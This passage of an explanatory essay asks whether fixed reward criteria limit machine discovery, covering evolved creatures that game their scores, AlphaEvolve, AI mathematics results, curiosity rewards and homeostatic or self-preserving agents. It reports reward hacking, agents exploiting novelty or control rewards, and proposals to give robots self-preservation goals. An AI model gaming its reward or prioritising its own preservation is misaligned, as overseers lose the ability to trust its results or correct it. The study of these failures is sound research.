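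One of their cases is Peter Krčah's attempt to evolve simulated creatures, made of blocks, that could jump.

1. He scored each creature by the greatest height that its centre of gravity reached. Many of the creatures jumped, but some grew into tall towers, which got high scores by standing still.
2. He changed the score to rule this out. The program noted which block was closest to the ground at the start and measured how far from the ground that block got. A tower that stood still would now score almost nothing.
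3. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better than the earlier jumpers. Each had a heavy head on top of a long pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled over, so that the foot swung up into the air as the head came down.

Krčah knew at once that this wasn't jumping, but only because he watched. The score never included his understanding of jumping, so a better search would have found the somersault sooner. Each fix to the score closed one loophole and left another.

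Reward hacking limits what a machine can achieve for its designer, but not necessarily what it can discover. The somersault was a rather ingenious discovery, but nothing in the program favored the behavior Krčah had in mind. Similarly, sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but people who use birth control can satisfy it without reproducing.

### A test that other organisms keep changing

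The fitness function in an evolutionary algorithm is a rule that somebody writes, and it usually stays the same throughout the search. Natural selection produced wings, eyes and brains without a written rule, so its success may not show that a fitness function is enough for open-ended discovery. An organism's fitness depends on how many descendants it leaves in a particular place among particular neighbours, and the neighbours are evolving too.

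How much a plant gains from a tall trunk depends on its neighbours. In an open meadow, a plant that puts its energy into a 3-metre trunk gains little, because there is plenty of light at ground level. Among neighbours 2 metres tall, the same plant gets more light than they do, but among neighbours 10 metres tall, it may die in the shade. The trunk's value changes without anyone editing a rule. Tall trees also give birds somewhere to nest and beetles something to eat. So natural selection keeps creating new problems as well as solving old ones, which an algorithm with a fixed target doesn't do.

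Lehman and Stanley mention that novelty itself sometimes directly helps an animal reproduce, because some animals prefer mates with rare appearances. They also cite biologists who think that selection isn't the main cause of growing complexity. On this view, life began about as simple as it could be, so random change could only make it more complex, and strong selection may even prevent progress by removing organisms that are temporarily worse off. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this view is controversial.

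Some researchers have tried to copy nature by leaving out the designer's target, but this is evidently not enough to keep new discoveries coming. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for a computer's resources. Parasites evolved, and then programs that were immune to them. In PolyWorld, creatures had only to survive, and they evolved flocking and foraging. But novelty was hard to sustain in Tierra and similar systems, and innovation seemed to slow down in PolyWorld as well. Evolving competitors against each other has similar problems. They may stop improving while still mediocre, cycle through the same strategies, or become so unequal that neither side can learn from the other.

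The criterion may not need to change for a machine to keep discovering things, because changes in the environment can make the same criterion harder to meet. The program that mastered Go kept the same simple reward throughout, but it practised against versions of itself, so winning kept getting harder.

### One reward, many abilities

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defends fixed criteria by proposing that an agent could acquire all the abilities we associate with intelligence by maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment. The designer specifies the reward, but the environment determines what the agent must learn to get it. A squirrel whose only goal was to avoid hunger would have to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deal with squirrels that steal. A robot rewarded only for keeping a kitchen clean would have to understand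 people well enough to predict when they would make a mess.

This is a good answer to the idea that a simple criterion produces only simple behaviour. It doesn't remove deception, because the claim is about what a sufficiently powerful learner could do, and the paper doesn't guarantee how long learning would take. Satinder Singh, who co-wrote the paper, had already shown with his boxes that weak learners do badly when their only reward is the thing the designer wants. Those results are compatible with this proposal if the difference is due to the strength of the learner.

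*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that human judgement can limit discovery. If a machine learns from people's opinions of its proposals, it can't learn to prefer an idea that those people underrate. Silver and Sutton want machines to act over long periods and learn from the measured consequences. For somebody who asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the system would adjust the combination according to whether the person was satisfied. The criterion therefore isn't entirely fixed, but a person still decides whether it is a good one.

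AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a more practical example. It searches for computer programs.

1. A person supplies a first program and an automatic scorer.
2. The system picks some earlier programs from a database, and a language model proposes changes to them.
3. The system runs the new programs, scores them, adds promising ones to the database and starts again.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of good programs, not just the best one, an idea taken partly from MAP-Elites. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method that had stood since 1969 used 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about three quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time. Nobody had described the winning programs in advance, but each problem needed a scorer, and Google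 DeepMind names this requirement as the method's main limitation.

### Does the proof check?

Mathematics suits this approach unusually well. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof by computer, so it can provide a fixed test that is very hard to pass with an invalid proof. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* lists mathematics, along with technology and art, among the human activities that have no single fixed goal, so one might have expected a fixed criterion to fail there.

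Criteria set by designers have not stopped AI models from producing new mathematics. In February 2026, AI models solved over half of ten research-level questions in a week, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May, an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that each solution took about three hours of computing on average, and Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the model mostly needed only one prompt. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous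 conjecture about prime numbers.

The October proofs, of which the Unique Games Conjecture is the best example, make it hard to maintain that AI searches well but doesn't invent. A defender of the argument about machines could still have said this in August, when Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, could sort AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

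The conjecture is about large systems of simple equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. The conjecture says that finding a choice that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard if the unknowns can take enough different values, so a fast general method almost certainly doesn't exist. One way to prove it requires a suitable code, a way of writing down a solution with so much repetition that a quick spot check reveals errors. Earlier attempts failed because of limitations in the two well-known codes they used. Aaronson (2026) reports that the AI found a new, tree-based code that avoids these limitations, and that the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz needed weeks of study with colleagues to understand the proof.

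Nobody could have said beforehand what this code would look like. People had been looking for a proof for years, and if they could have described it they would have had it. They could only say what a proof had to establish, and that turned out to be enough. The argument about machines confuses having a test for a good result with being able to describe the result in advance, when only the test is needed to recognise one.

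It doesn't look like an isolated case. The October results range from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, and Hindustan Times reports that many of the problems had stumped experts for decades. The results include a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Zvi says is enough for many purposes.

The fixed test can't be the whole explanation, though. A proof that is nine tenths finished fails the check just as a page of nonsense does, so the test doesn't measure progress. A search guided only by this test would be worse off than the robots in the maze. These models must have some other way to tell promising approaches from hopeless ones. They presumably learn this partly from the human mathematics they read in training. They also learn it from practice. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that answers in mathematics are right or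 wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. Training against a fixed standard thus gives them something like a value function, a way of judging progress that no designer wrote down.

There may still be routes that such a system can't find. The model failed on about nine tenths of the problems, and OpenAI hasn't released data on which ones. They may be deceptive problems, where every sensible first step leads to a dead end, or the model may have needed more than three hours.

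### Games without instructions

In all of these cases, somebody told the machine what to aim for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well a player does without a stated goal. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a few possible actions, but no rules. It has to experiment to learn what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, and then win without wasting too many moves.

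An agent that wins such a game has inferred a goal that nobody stated, which takes more than following instructions. But the game's designer chose that goal and hid it, and the player learns that a guess was correct when the next level begins. Finding out what somebody else wants is a different skill from deciding what to want. A player who invented a better game instead of pursuing the designer's goal would score nothing.

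### Choosing the problem

A proof checker can't help with that decision, because it accepts a proof that 2 + 3 = 5 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There are infinitely many true statements, nearly all of them pointless, and the checker doesn't rank them. A fixed criterion of the kind that worked so well in 2026 therefore does limit what a machine can discover, since it can't select which problem to work on. Once a problem is posed, such a criterion is enough for solving it if it really captures the problem. It leaves the machine to find its own route to a solution, which learning and variety can make possible.

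People decided which problems were worth working on. Erdős posed thousands of questions, some of them ambiguously, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before putting it on his list (Quanta Magazine, 2026). OpenAI drew on problems that mathematicians had left open. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a benchmark from unsolved problems and relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank their significance (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026).

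A small mistake at this stage can spoil everything after it. Over a weekend in November, volunteers set their AI agents to work on a website called Left to Solve, which soon listed more than 2,600 solved problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some of the solutions were valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. Somebody had mistranslated the original problems into Lean, and the agents proved the mistranslated versions. Lean correctly accepted these proofs, but they didn't solve the intended problems.

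Many mathematicians think that the choice of problem matters more than the answer. In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), Quanta's mathematics editor, Jordana Cepelewicz, says that people pose problems mainly because working on them is interesting and leads to tools and questions that nobody was looking for. *Slopocalypse*, a hostile blog post about the October release, calls solved problems a proxy for new understanding. On this view, the episode is a kind of reward hacking, in which AI companies get credit for solving problems without producing the understanding that makes them worth solving. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a similar complaint in an open letter about using unsolved problems to test AI models.

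They have a point about what the test measures. But a new code that proves the Unique Games Conjecture is surely a gain in understanding once people have worked through it, as Moshkovitz and her colleagues are doing. The more lasting worry is the supply of good conjectures. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that this supply is limited, and that it has been renewed because mathematicians struggling with one problem develop a "taste" that leads them to the next. A model that goes straight to a proof may pass many interesting questions with no incentive to record them.

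A designer could try to reward the model for doing so, but it is hard to choose a measure. If the reward depended on how many later papers took up a question, the model could pose many easy variations on a fashionable one. If it depended on difficulty, the model could ask for the billionth digit of an unimportant number.

A fixed rule can still be useful. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that proposed conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. A later version kept a conjecture only if it held for every graph the program knew and gave a sharper estimate for at least one of those graphs than all earlier conjectures did. This fixed criterion produced some conjectures good enough for leading mathematicians to spend time on. In 1988 Fan Chung published a proof of one, about the average distance between points in a network. But the criterion worked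 only within a subject Fajtlowicz had chosen, and Chung decided which conjecture deserved a proof.

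## Can curiosity stand in for a goal?

Curiosity often leads people to problems that nobody set them, as when they notice something odd and want to know why. If a program could do the same, it might not need a person to choose its problems. The liking for boxes that evolved in Singh's simulated agents was a start, but it took a long search to find and would be useless in a world without boxes. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that would make an agent explore any world.

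*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic if an agent can compute it from what it observes in its own lifetime, without using hidden facts about its environment. A designer still writes the formula, but the same formula can be used in a maze or a chemistry laboratory. Most of the research builds on a few formulas.

### Four rewards for exploring

The simplest one rewards an agent for being wrong. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used prediction error in this way in 1991:

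r = |s′ − f(s, a)|

Here, s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and f(s, a) is the next state the agent predicted. Suppose an agent pushes a ball and predicts that it will roll 2 metres, but it rolls 5. The reward is the difference, 3. Once the agent predicts 5 metres, the reward falls to 0, and the agent has to find something else it can't predict to earn more.

Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding improvement. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed this idea, which researchers call learning progress:

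r = error before learning − error after learning

If one push of the ball moves the agent's prediction from 2 metres to 4, its error drops from 3 to 1 and the reward is 2.

Information gain, which goes back to work by the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956, measures how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs:

IG = Σ p_new(θ) · log₂ [p_new(θ) / p_old(θ)]

Each θ is one possible account of how the world works, and p_old and p_new are its probabilities before and after the observation. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, a player guesses a hidden row of coloured pegs and learns how close each guess was. Suppose 1,000 codes are equally likely and the next answer rules out all but 125. The probability of each remaining code rises eightfold, so the player gains log₂ 8 = 3 bits. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

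Empowerment dates from 2005. It measures how much an agent can do, rather than how much it has learned:

𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. H(S′ | s) is high when many different states could come next, and H(S′ | A, s) is high when the next state is still uncertain after the agent has picked its action. The formula uses the mix of actions, p(a), that makes the difference between the two largest. In Belikov's example, an agent in the middle of a grid can move up, down, left or right. Each of the four outcomes has a probability of 0.25, so H(S′ | s) = −4 × (0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 2 bits. The action settles the outcome, so H(S′ | A, s) is 0 and empowerment is 2 bits. If the floor were so slippery that every action led to one of the four squares at random, both quantities would be 2 bits and empowerment would be 0.

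Looking only one step ahead can miss real control. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, then chooses between them again, and a lamp lights only if the two presses differed. The first press has no visible effect. If the agent forgets which button it pressed first, it can't control the lamp with the second press either, so each press seems to give 0 bits of control, even though the two together give 1 bit.

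### Stuck in front of a screen

Prediction error has a well-known weakness as a reward. If a screen somewhere in the maze shows random static, the agent can never predict the next image, so it can earn reward forever by watching.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, show exactly where the problem comes from. They measure surprise as −log p, where p is the probability that a well-informed agent gave to what it then saw, and prove that

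average surprise = information gain + noise that nobody could predict

As an agent learns, its observations give it less new information, but random noise stays just as surprising. A screen that shows one of eight pictures at random gives 3 bits of surprise each time the agent looks and teaches it nothing. An agent rewarded for surprise will still prefer that screen to an unexplored room that offers 2 bits of surprise, all of it informative.

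In one experiment, agents played Mastermind to gather information about the code. In the ordinary game, agents rewarded for surprise did about as well as agents trained directly on the task. In another version, any peg of one colour turned into a random colour before the game gave its answer. Agents rewarded for surprise then did worse than agents that guessed at random.

The 2021 study *End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation* put a screen of random pixels in a maze. An agent learning from scratch with ICM, a popular curiosity method, soon stopped exploring. Belikov thinks there are easy ways around the problem. For example, a network can learn to guess the agent's action from the states before and after it. The agent then measures surprise only in the features this network uses, which should exclude static that its actions don't affect.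 But ICM already uses this filter and the agent still stalled, so the workaround seems less dependable than Belikov suggests.

Learning progress is a more principled solution, since static teaches the agent nothing and so earns it nothing. The drawback is the cost. To find out how much an observation helped, a program normally has to retrain its model of the world and test it again, over and over. Elmoznino and colleagues avoid this by using in-context learning, the ability of models such as language models to pick up a pattern from the data in front of them without any change to their weights. Their reward for an observation is

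r = Σ [log₂ p(later observation, with this one visible) − log₂ p(later observation, with this one hidden)]

where p is the model's prediction and the sum covers everything that the agent observes afterwards. Suppose there is only one later answer in a game of Mastermind. The model gives it a probability of 1/2 if it can see the present answer and 1/8 if it can't. The reward is −1 − (−3) = 2 bits. Agents trained on this reward continued to play well when the game contained the unreliable colour.

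Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can match information gain in every environment. One reason is that when one event leads to another, an observation may help predict the next one just because it came right before, without revealing anything about how the world works. Their reward comes close to information gain over long runs when each result depends only on the latest action and some fixed hidden rules, as in Mastermind.

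Noisy screens can distract people too. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 57 people moved between images by pressing buttons. Three of the images paid 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs, and the players had to reach a paying image five times. A side region contained 50 images that appeared at random and never paid. People who had found only the 2-franc image kept returning to this region, and the time they spent searching didn't fall from one round to the next. Some people who had already found the 4-franc image also went back, although they knew there was nothing better to find. A model that sought novelty explained these choices better than models that sought surprise or information gain. So the attraction to useless novelty is a flaw in human curiosity too, and a machine that copied us closely would share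 it.

### Camping on a toy

An agent that seeks empowerment will ignore static because it can't control the static, but it may fixate on something it controls too easily. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy". A switch with 16 settings offers log₂ 16 = 4 bits of control, twice as much as standing in the middle of the grid. An agent rewarded for using its options could flip the switch at random forever, while one rewarded merely for having options could stand beside the switch and do nothing.

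An agent can also use symbols as its toy, earning reward by writing random ones in a notebook. Two agents can earn reward by sending each other arbitrary messages, as long as each replies predictably. Information gain has a similar problem if it counts information about the world's current state as well as its rules. Every throw of a fair die then gives log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, however many times the agent has thrown it.

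Rewards for novelty tend to run out. Suppose an agent's reward for entering a square is 1 divided by the number of times it has been there. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. Once the agent has visited every square a hundred times, it gets almost no reward for going anywhere. Some programs rescale the scores within each batch of runs, which hides this problem. The most unusual run in a batch still gets a high score even when all the runs are nearly alike, so the agent can keep collecting reward while doing less and less that is new.

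Combining rewards can help, since one may discourage the behaviour that another encourages. Belikov describes an agent that edits images and earns rewards for control, structure and variety. A reward for control alone might lead it to produce noise, and a reward for structure alone might lead it to produce the same checkerboard every time. Even with all three rewards, it could cycle indefinitely through a limited set of varied, orderly images.

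Belikov doubts that changing the agent alone can stop camping. People also get hooked on video games, he points out, but even addicts have to stop because their resources run out. He therefore suggests giving artificial agents a store of energy. Every action would use some of it, and an agent low on energy would move erratically, which would reduce its empowerment. An agent driven only by empowerment would then have a reason to leave the switch and find food. Belikov proposes testing this in a world of predators and prey. If it works, the need for energy will explain much of the success, because curiosity alone would have kept the agent at the switch.

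### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Despite these problems, curiosity has helped machines learn. The best-known early success was in Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game where the player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. Most earlier agents had scored little or nothing. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues added a reward for reaching screens that a network predicted poorly, and their agent beat the average human score.

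Herald Business' *Curiosity made robots learn like children* describes a recent study that also found a large effect, in which researchers in Okinawa trained simulated robots to follow commands. Robots that earned points only for completing tasks succeeded 41% of the time after 60,000 rounds of training, while robots that also earned points for wrong predictions and for moving in new ways succeeded 85.1% of the time. Midway through training, the second group wandered around as if playing and did badly at their tasks, but they improved sharply later. In both studies the agents also earned a reward for the task itself, so curiosity helped them reach a goal that a designer had already chosen.

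*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares children, adults and AI agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools, find food and fight monsters. According to the study's 2025 preprint, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes. The researchers explained the buttons but gave them no goal, and the screen showed no score.

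They also trained 13 agents on each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. One reward was for visiting varied states, and another for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. The third was a hand-written reward for staying healthy and unlocking the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. They then measured how much of the map each player covered and how many achievements it unlocked.

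Adults beat both kinds of curious agent on every measure. The agents with the hand-written reward also beat the curious ones on most measures, and matched the adults on the average number of achievements per game. Agents needed over a hundred times as many interactions as people to reach similar scores. Some of this gap must come from experience, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before. The hand-written reward had an unfair advantage, because it was given for the same achievements the researchers used to measure exploration. Still, agents trained with two of the better general-purpose rewards did not achieve what an ordinary adult did in 20 minutes without instructions.

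The study also examined which formula best matched human behaviour. People who explored more successfully had higher entropy, meaning they spent their time in a wider variety of situations, and higher empowerment. Information gain didn't predict success, perhaps because a player can gain information by trying every button everywhere, even though most buttons do nothing. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents should look for variety early on and for control later.

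This is a reasonable suggestion for engineers, but it is weaker evidence about what motivates people. The researchers calculated empowerment from the actions each player had tried and added it up over the situations the player had encountered. Anyone who did more in the game would tend to score higher, whether or not they wanted control.

Many of the children talked to themselves while they played, sometimes stating goals such as "I need meat!" Among the ten who spoke enough to analyse, those who devoted more of their speech to goals unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. Asking questions aloud had no such link to achievements. The sample is tiny, and Lidayan and colleagues call the finding preliminary. But it fits the idea that children explore partly by setting themselves small goals, which none of the four formulas requires an agent to do.

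### An agent that picks its own goals

In December 2025, Gershman proposed "subjective functions" as a way to produce such goals. A subjective function is a criterion the agent uses to choose a goal, based on features of the agent itself, such as its current expectations. While pursuing a goal, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise.

Gershman's main example is expected prediction error. It adds up the reward prediction errors that lie ahead, counting later ones for less. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

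U(g) = V(g) − V̂(g)

V(g) is the value that the agent would really get by pursuing the goal, and V̂(g) is its current estimate of that value. Imagine a robot that is choosing between three goals:

| Goal | Real value V | Estimate V̂ | Expected prediction error U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door it has often opened | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Walk through a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a ladder it is starting to master | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

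The robot chooses the ladder. As it practises, its estimate rises towards 0.6, the ladder stops being attractive, and it moves on. Static doesn't attract it, because the formula counts only how well the robot does at its goals, and results worse than expected count against a goal. The robot also can't game the formula by rating every result highly, because it would then expect high ratings, and results would never be better than expected.

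But the robot has no access to the column of real values. If it did, it would already have changed its estimate for the ladder to 0.6. It has to guess which goals will turn out better than its estimates, and Gershman acknowledges that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm.

Such a robot would choose its own goals, but its designer would still choose the formula for picking them. Two robots with the same formula and different histories would choose different goals that nobody had written down in advance. Gershman points out that, technically, any subjective function is as good as any other. He prefers expected prediction error because it meets five criteria of his own, including that it covers a broad range of goals and that the agent moves on quickly after achieving one. An engineer who wanted a robot to spend its life perfecting one skill would reject these criteria and pick another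 function. The designer also decides which states can count as goals.

*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) shows that what counts as a diverse set of skills depends on the measure of difference a user supplies. The program learns skills that differ from one another as much as possible by that measure. In a simple two-dimensional world, a measure based on direction produced skills that took the agent different ways from the centre, while a measure based on spread produced skills that differed in how widely the agent roamed.

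With curiosity, the designer chooses only the rule by which the machine picks its goals. People are in a similar position, since their basic likes and dislikes came from evolution. This answers the complaint that a machine can pursue only goals that somebody gave it, but whether the goals are any good still depends on the rule.

### Thirty hours on an island

Language models offer another way to get self-chosen goals, without any formula for curiosity. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent controlled a body with written commands and could keep notes in files. Each agent spent 30 hours there with no task and no score. The researchers reset the island every hour but kept the notes.

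The agents built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and threw cubes through the ring. One drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Another set a record of 50 juggling catches, noticed that its throws had been too short to count, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. This is the opposite of reward hacking, because the agent gave up a good score that didn't reflect what it had been trying to do.

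The researchers then gave these agents four tasks and compared them with fresh copies that had no notes. When asked to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the fresh ones 3.5. Experience also helped with building many small towers, though not with building a single tall one. Most of the agents had learned that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, the number of towers it built fell from six to two. Six agents learned that they could throw a cube much higher mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. Some agents had also written down false beliefs, and one built taller towers after the researchers deleted its mistaken note about stacking.

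This is good evidence that undirected activity can teach a machine useful skills. It is weaker evidence that the machine was curious of its own accord, because the designers had written a file describing the agent as curious and easily bored. elDiarioAR's *Una IA abandonada en una isla desierta virtual inventa sus propios juegos* quotes the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu, who says that the models might really be playing but that the paper doesn't establish it. The games came largely from human culture, which the model knew from its training. An agent that spells its name in cubes or lays out the constellation of Orion draws on people's ideas of what is worth doing.

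The agents' new skills also became useful in the tests only because someone else supplied the tasks. Nothing on the island made putting objects on a hilltop more important than drawing a sailboat.

### Which questions are worth asking

Curiosity gives a machine some basis for choosing problems. Unlike a proof checker, a machine rewarded for learning progress would ignore 2 + 3 = 5, because it has nothing left to learn from it. It would also ignore a string of random digits, because it could never learn to predict them, and it would eventually give up on a problem if it kept making no progress. This looks a little like a mathematician's taste for problems that are hard but not too hard.

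But there are endless things to learn, and most of them don't matter. A machine could make steady progress for years at predicting which table each customer of a café will choose. To show how doggedly people pursue arbitrary goals, Gershman mentions a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. Under expected prediction error, that project would score as highly as curing a disease if both promised the same amount of pleasant surprise. Information gain has the same problem, since finding out which of eight drawers holds a sock yields 3 bits, the same as finding out which of eight drugs will save a patient.

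Empowerment comes closer to the ordinary idea of importance, since health, money and tools are useful for almost any purpose. It might lead a machine to prefer the patient's recovery if the patient could help it later. But options are valuable mainly because some of them are worth taking, and empowerment doesn't indicate which. Engineers usually deal with this by adding curiosity to some other reward, as the researchers in Okinawa did. They then have to decide how to weigh the two, for example how many bits of information would justify breaking the robot's arm.

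## Can a machine be given needs and emotions that set its priorities?

Animals protect their bodies because injury hurts, and they weigh hunger, fear and tiredness against their curiosity. A robot rewarded only for information has none of these other motives, so it has no reason to protect its arm. Several research groups have tried to give machines something similar, either as bodily needs or as states that function like emotions.

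In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri argues that a machine could be motivated without feeling anything. He suspects that when people are hungry, a deeper process produces both the feeling of being driven and the act of going out for food, though people tend to assume that the feeling causes the action. *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons, becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry, and it is hard to believe that it feels driven as a person does. The worm doesn't prove that Suri is right about people, but it shows that needs can change behaviour in a very simple system.

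### Reward as relief

Most work on artificial needs goes back to Hull. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gives the modern version of his theory, in which reward is the fall in drive, and drive is the distance from an ideal level, or set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20. At an energy level of 60 the reward is +20, but at 95 the meal overshoots to 115 and the reward is −10, so designers don't have to write a separate rule for when to stop eating.

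For several needs at once, the formula is

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where h is the present level of a need, h* is its set point, and n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the animal moves away from the set point. The example above used n = m = 1. Keramati and Gutkin show that the formula matches animal behaviour better when n is greater than m and both are above 1. The table compares the reward for the same meal under two settings. The two columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

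| Animal's state | Reward if n = 1, m = 1 | Reward if n = 4, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy 60, not thirsty | 40 − 20 = +20 | 1,600 − 400 = +1,200 |
| Energy 80, not thirsty | 20 − 0 = +20 | 400 − 0 = +400 |
| Energy 95, not thirsty | 5 − 15 = −10 | 25 − 225 = −200 |
| Energy 60, water 40 below its set point | 80 − 60 = +20 | 2,263 − 1,649 = +614 |

In the right-hand column, the meal is worth three times as much at 60 as at 80, and thirst roughly halves its value. Real animals show both effects. For example, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. So under the formula, priorities shift with the animal's condition, without a fixed ranking of needs.

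Keramati and Gutkin also proved that if an agent discounts later rewards, maximizing this reward minimizes its total deviation from the set points. Without discounting, an animal at 60 that starved down to 20 and then ate its way up to 100 would earn −40 + 80 = 40, the same as if it had eaten straight away. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, starving first earns only −40 + 72 = 32. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives the same reward from a more general mathematical problem.

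An agent of this kind can also act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but the drop faded over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had begun to compensate in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to compensate in advance.

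The researchers chose the set points and exponents for their simulations, and suggest that evolution tunes them in animals. They checked the results against animal behaviour but didn't measure whether homeostatic reward makes a machine more capable than ordinary reward does.

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes a newer agent with three needs that it must meet to survive in a virtual world. The agent keeps the needs separate, so that each must be met in its own right, but it reduces everything to one number when it chooses what to do. Its makers say that its mistakes register as distressing feelings. Suri's distinction applies here, because an agent could use its needs to choose actions in this way whether or not it feels distress.

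### A body that can break

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio want machines to have more at stake than the "energy" in many programs, which is just a number that affects the score. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they point out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. They propose building machines from soft materials and giving them the overarching goal of preserving themselves, as organisms do. They cite work on electronic skin that can locate damage and on materials that repair themselves. They expect such a robot to have an equivalent of feeling, which would motivate it and help it evaluate its own behaviour.

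*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines vulnerability as a loop in which the state of an agent's body affects its ability to look after that body. For instance, a robot with a damaged wheel takes longer to reach the repair station and may suffer more damage on the way.

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tested a software version of this idea on a network that classifies handwritten digits.

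1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, the network can "ingest" the digit in front of it or reject it.
2. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raises the network's learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers it.
3. The network tries out both choices on recent images and ingests the digit only if this would make it more accurate.
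4. Meanwhile, the researchers keep swapping labels. After one swap, every picture of a 0 counts as a "nine" and every picture of a 9 as a "zero".

The vulnerable network did slightly worse than one with a constant learning rate when the labels never changed. When the researchers swapped two labels every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving.

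Man and colleagues measured a gain, but vulnerability may not explain it. A network that adjusts its learning rate should cope better with constant change than one that can't. An ordinary program could test a higher and a lower rate every 100 images and keep whichever worked best, without needing anything from the digits. Man and colleagues compared their network only with a constant rate and a randomly wandering one, not with standard methods that adjust the rate automatically. In their published pseudocode, the change in learning rate follows the network's own reading of the digit, even if that reading is wrong. A mistake therefore never produces an unexpected effect, which removes much of the danger. The network's "need" is to be accurate at a task the researchers chose.

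A machine can have something at stake without having a soft body. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes that an internal quantity can be at stake for a system if it affects the system's ability to keep acting, and the system monitors it and changes its behaviour accordingly. Battery charge or sensor damage would qualify. This seems a better test than softness because it requires more than vulnerability. A wine glass is extremely vulnerable, but nothing in it responds to danger.

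Giving robots a goal of self-preservation has an obvious risk, which Man and colleagues acknowledge. Their suggested remedy is to give such robots empathy as well. Yoshida and Man tested this on pairs of simulated agents, in which one agent could reach food and the other couldn't. They compared three main versions of the agent with the food:

- one that responded only to its own energy level
- one that could also observe its partner's energy level
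- one whose own drive included half of its partner's drive.

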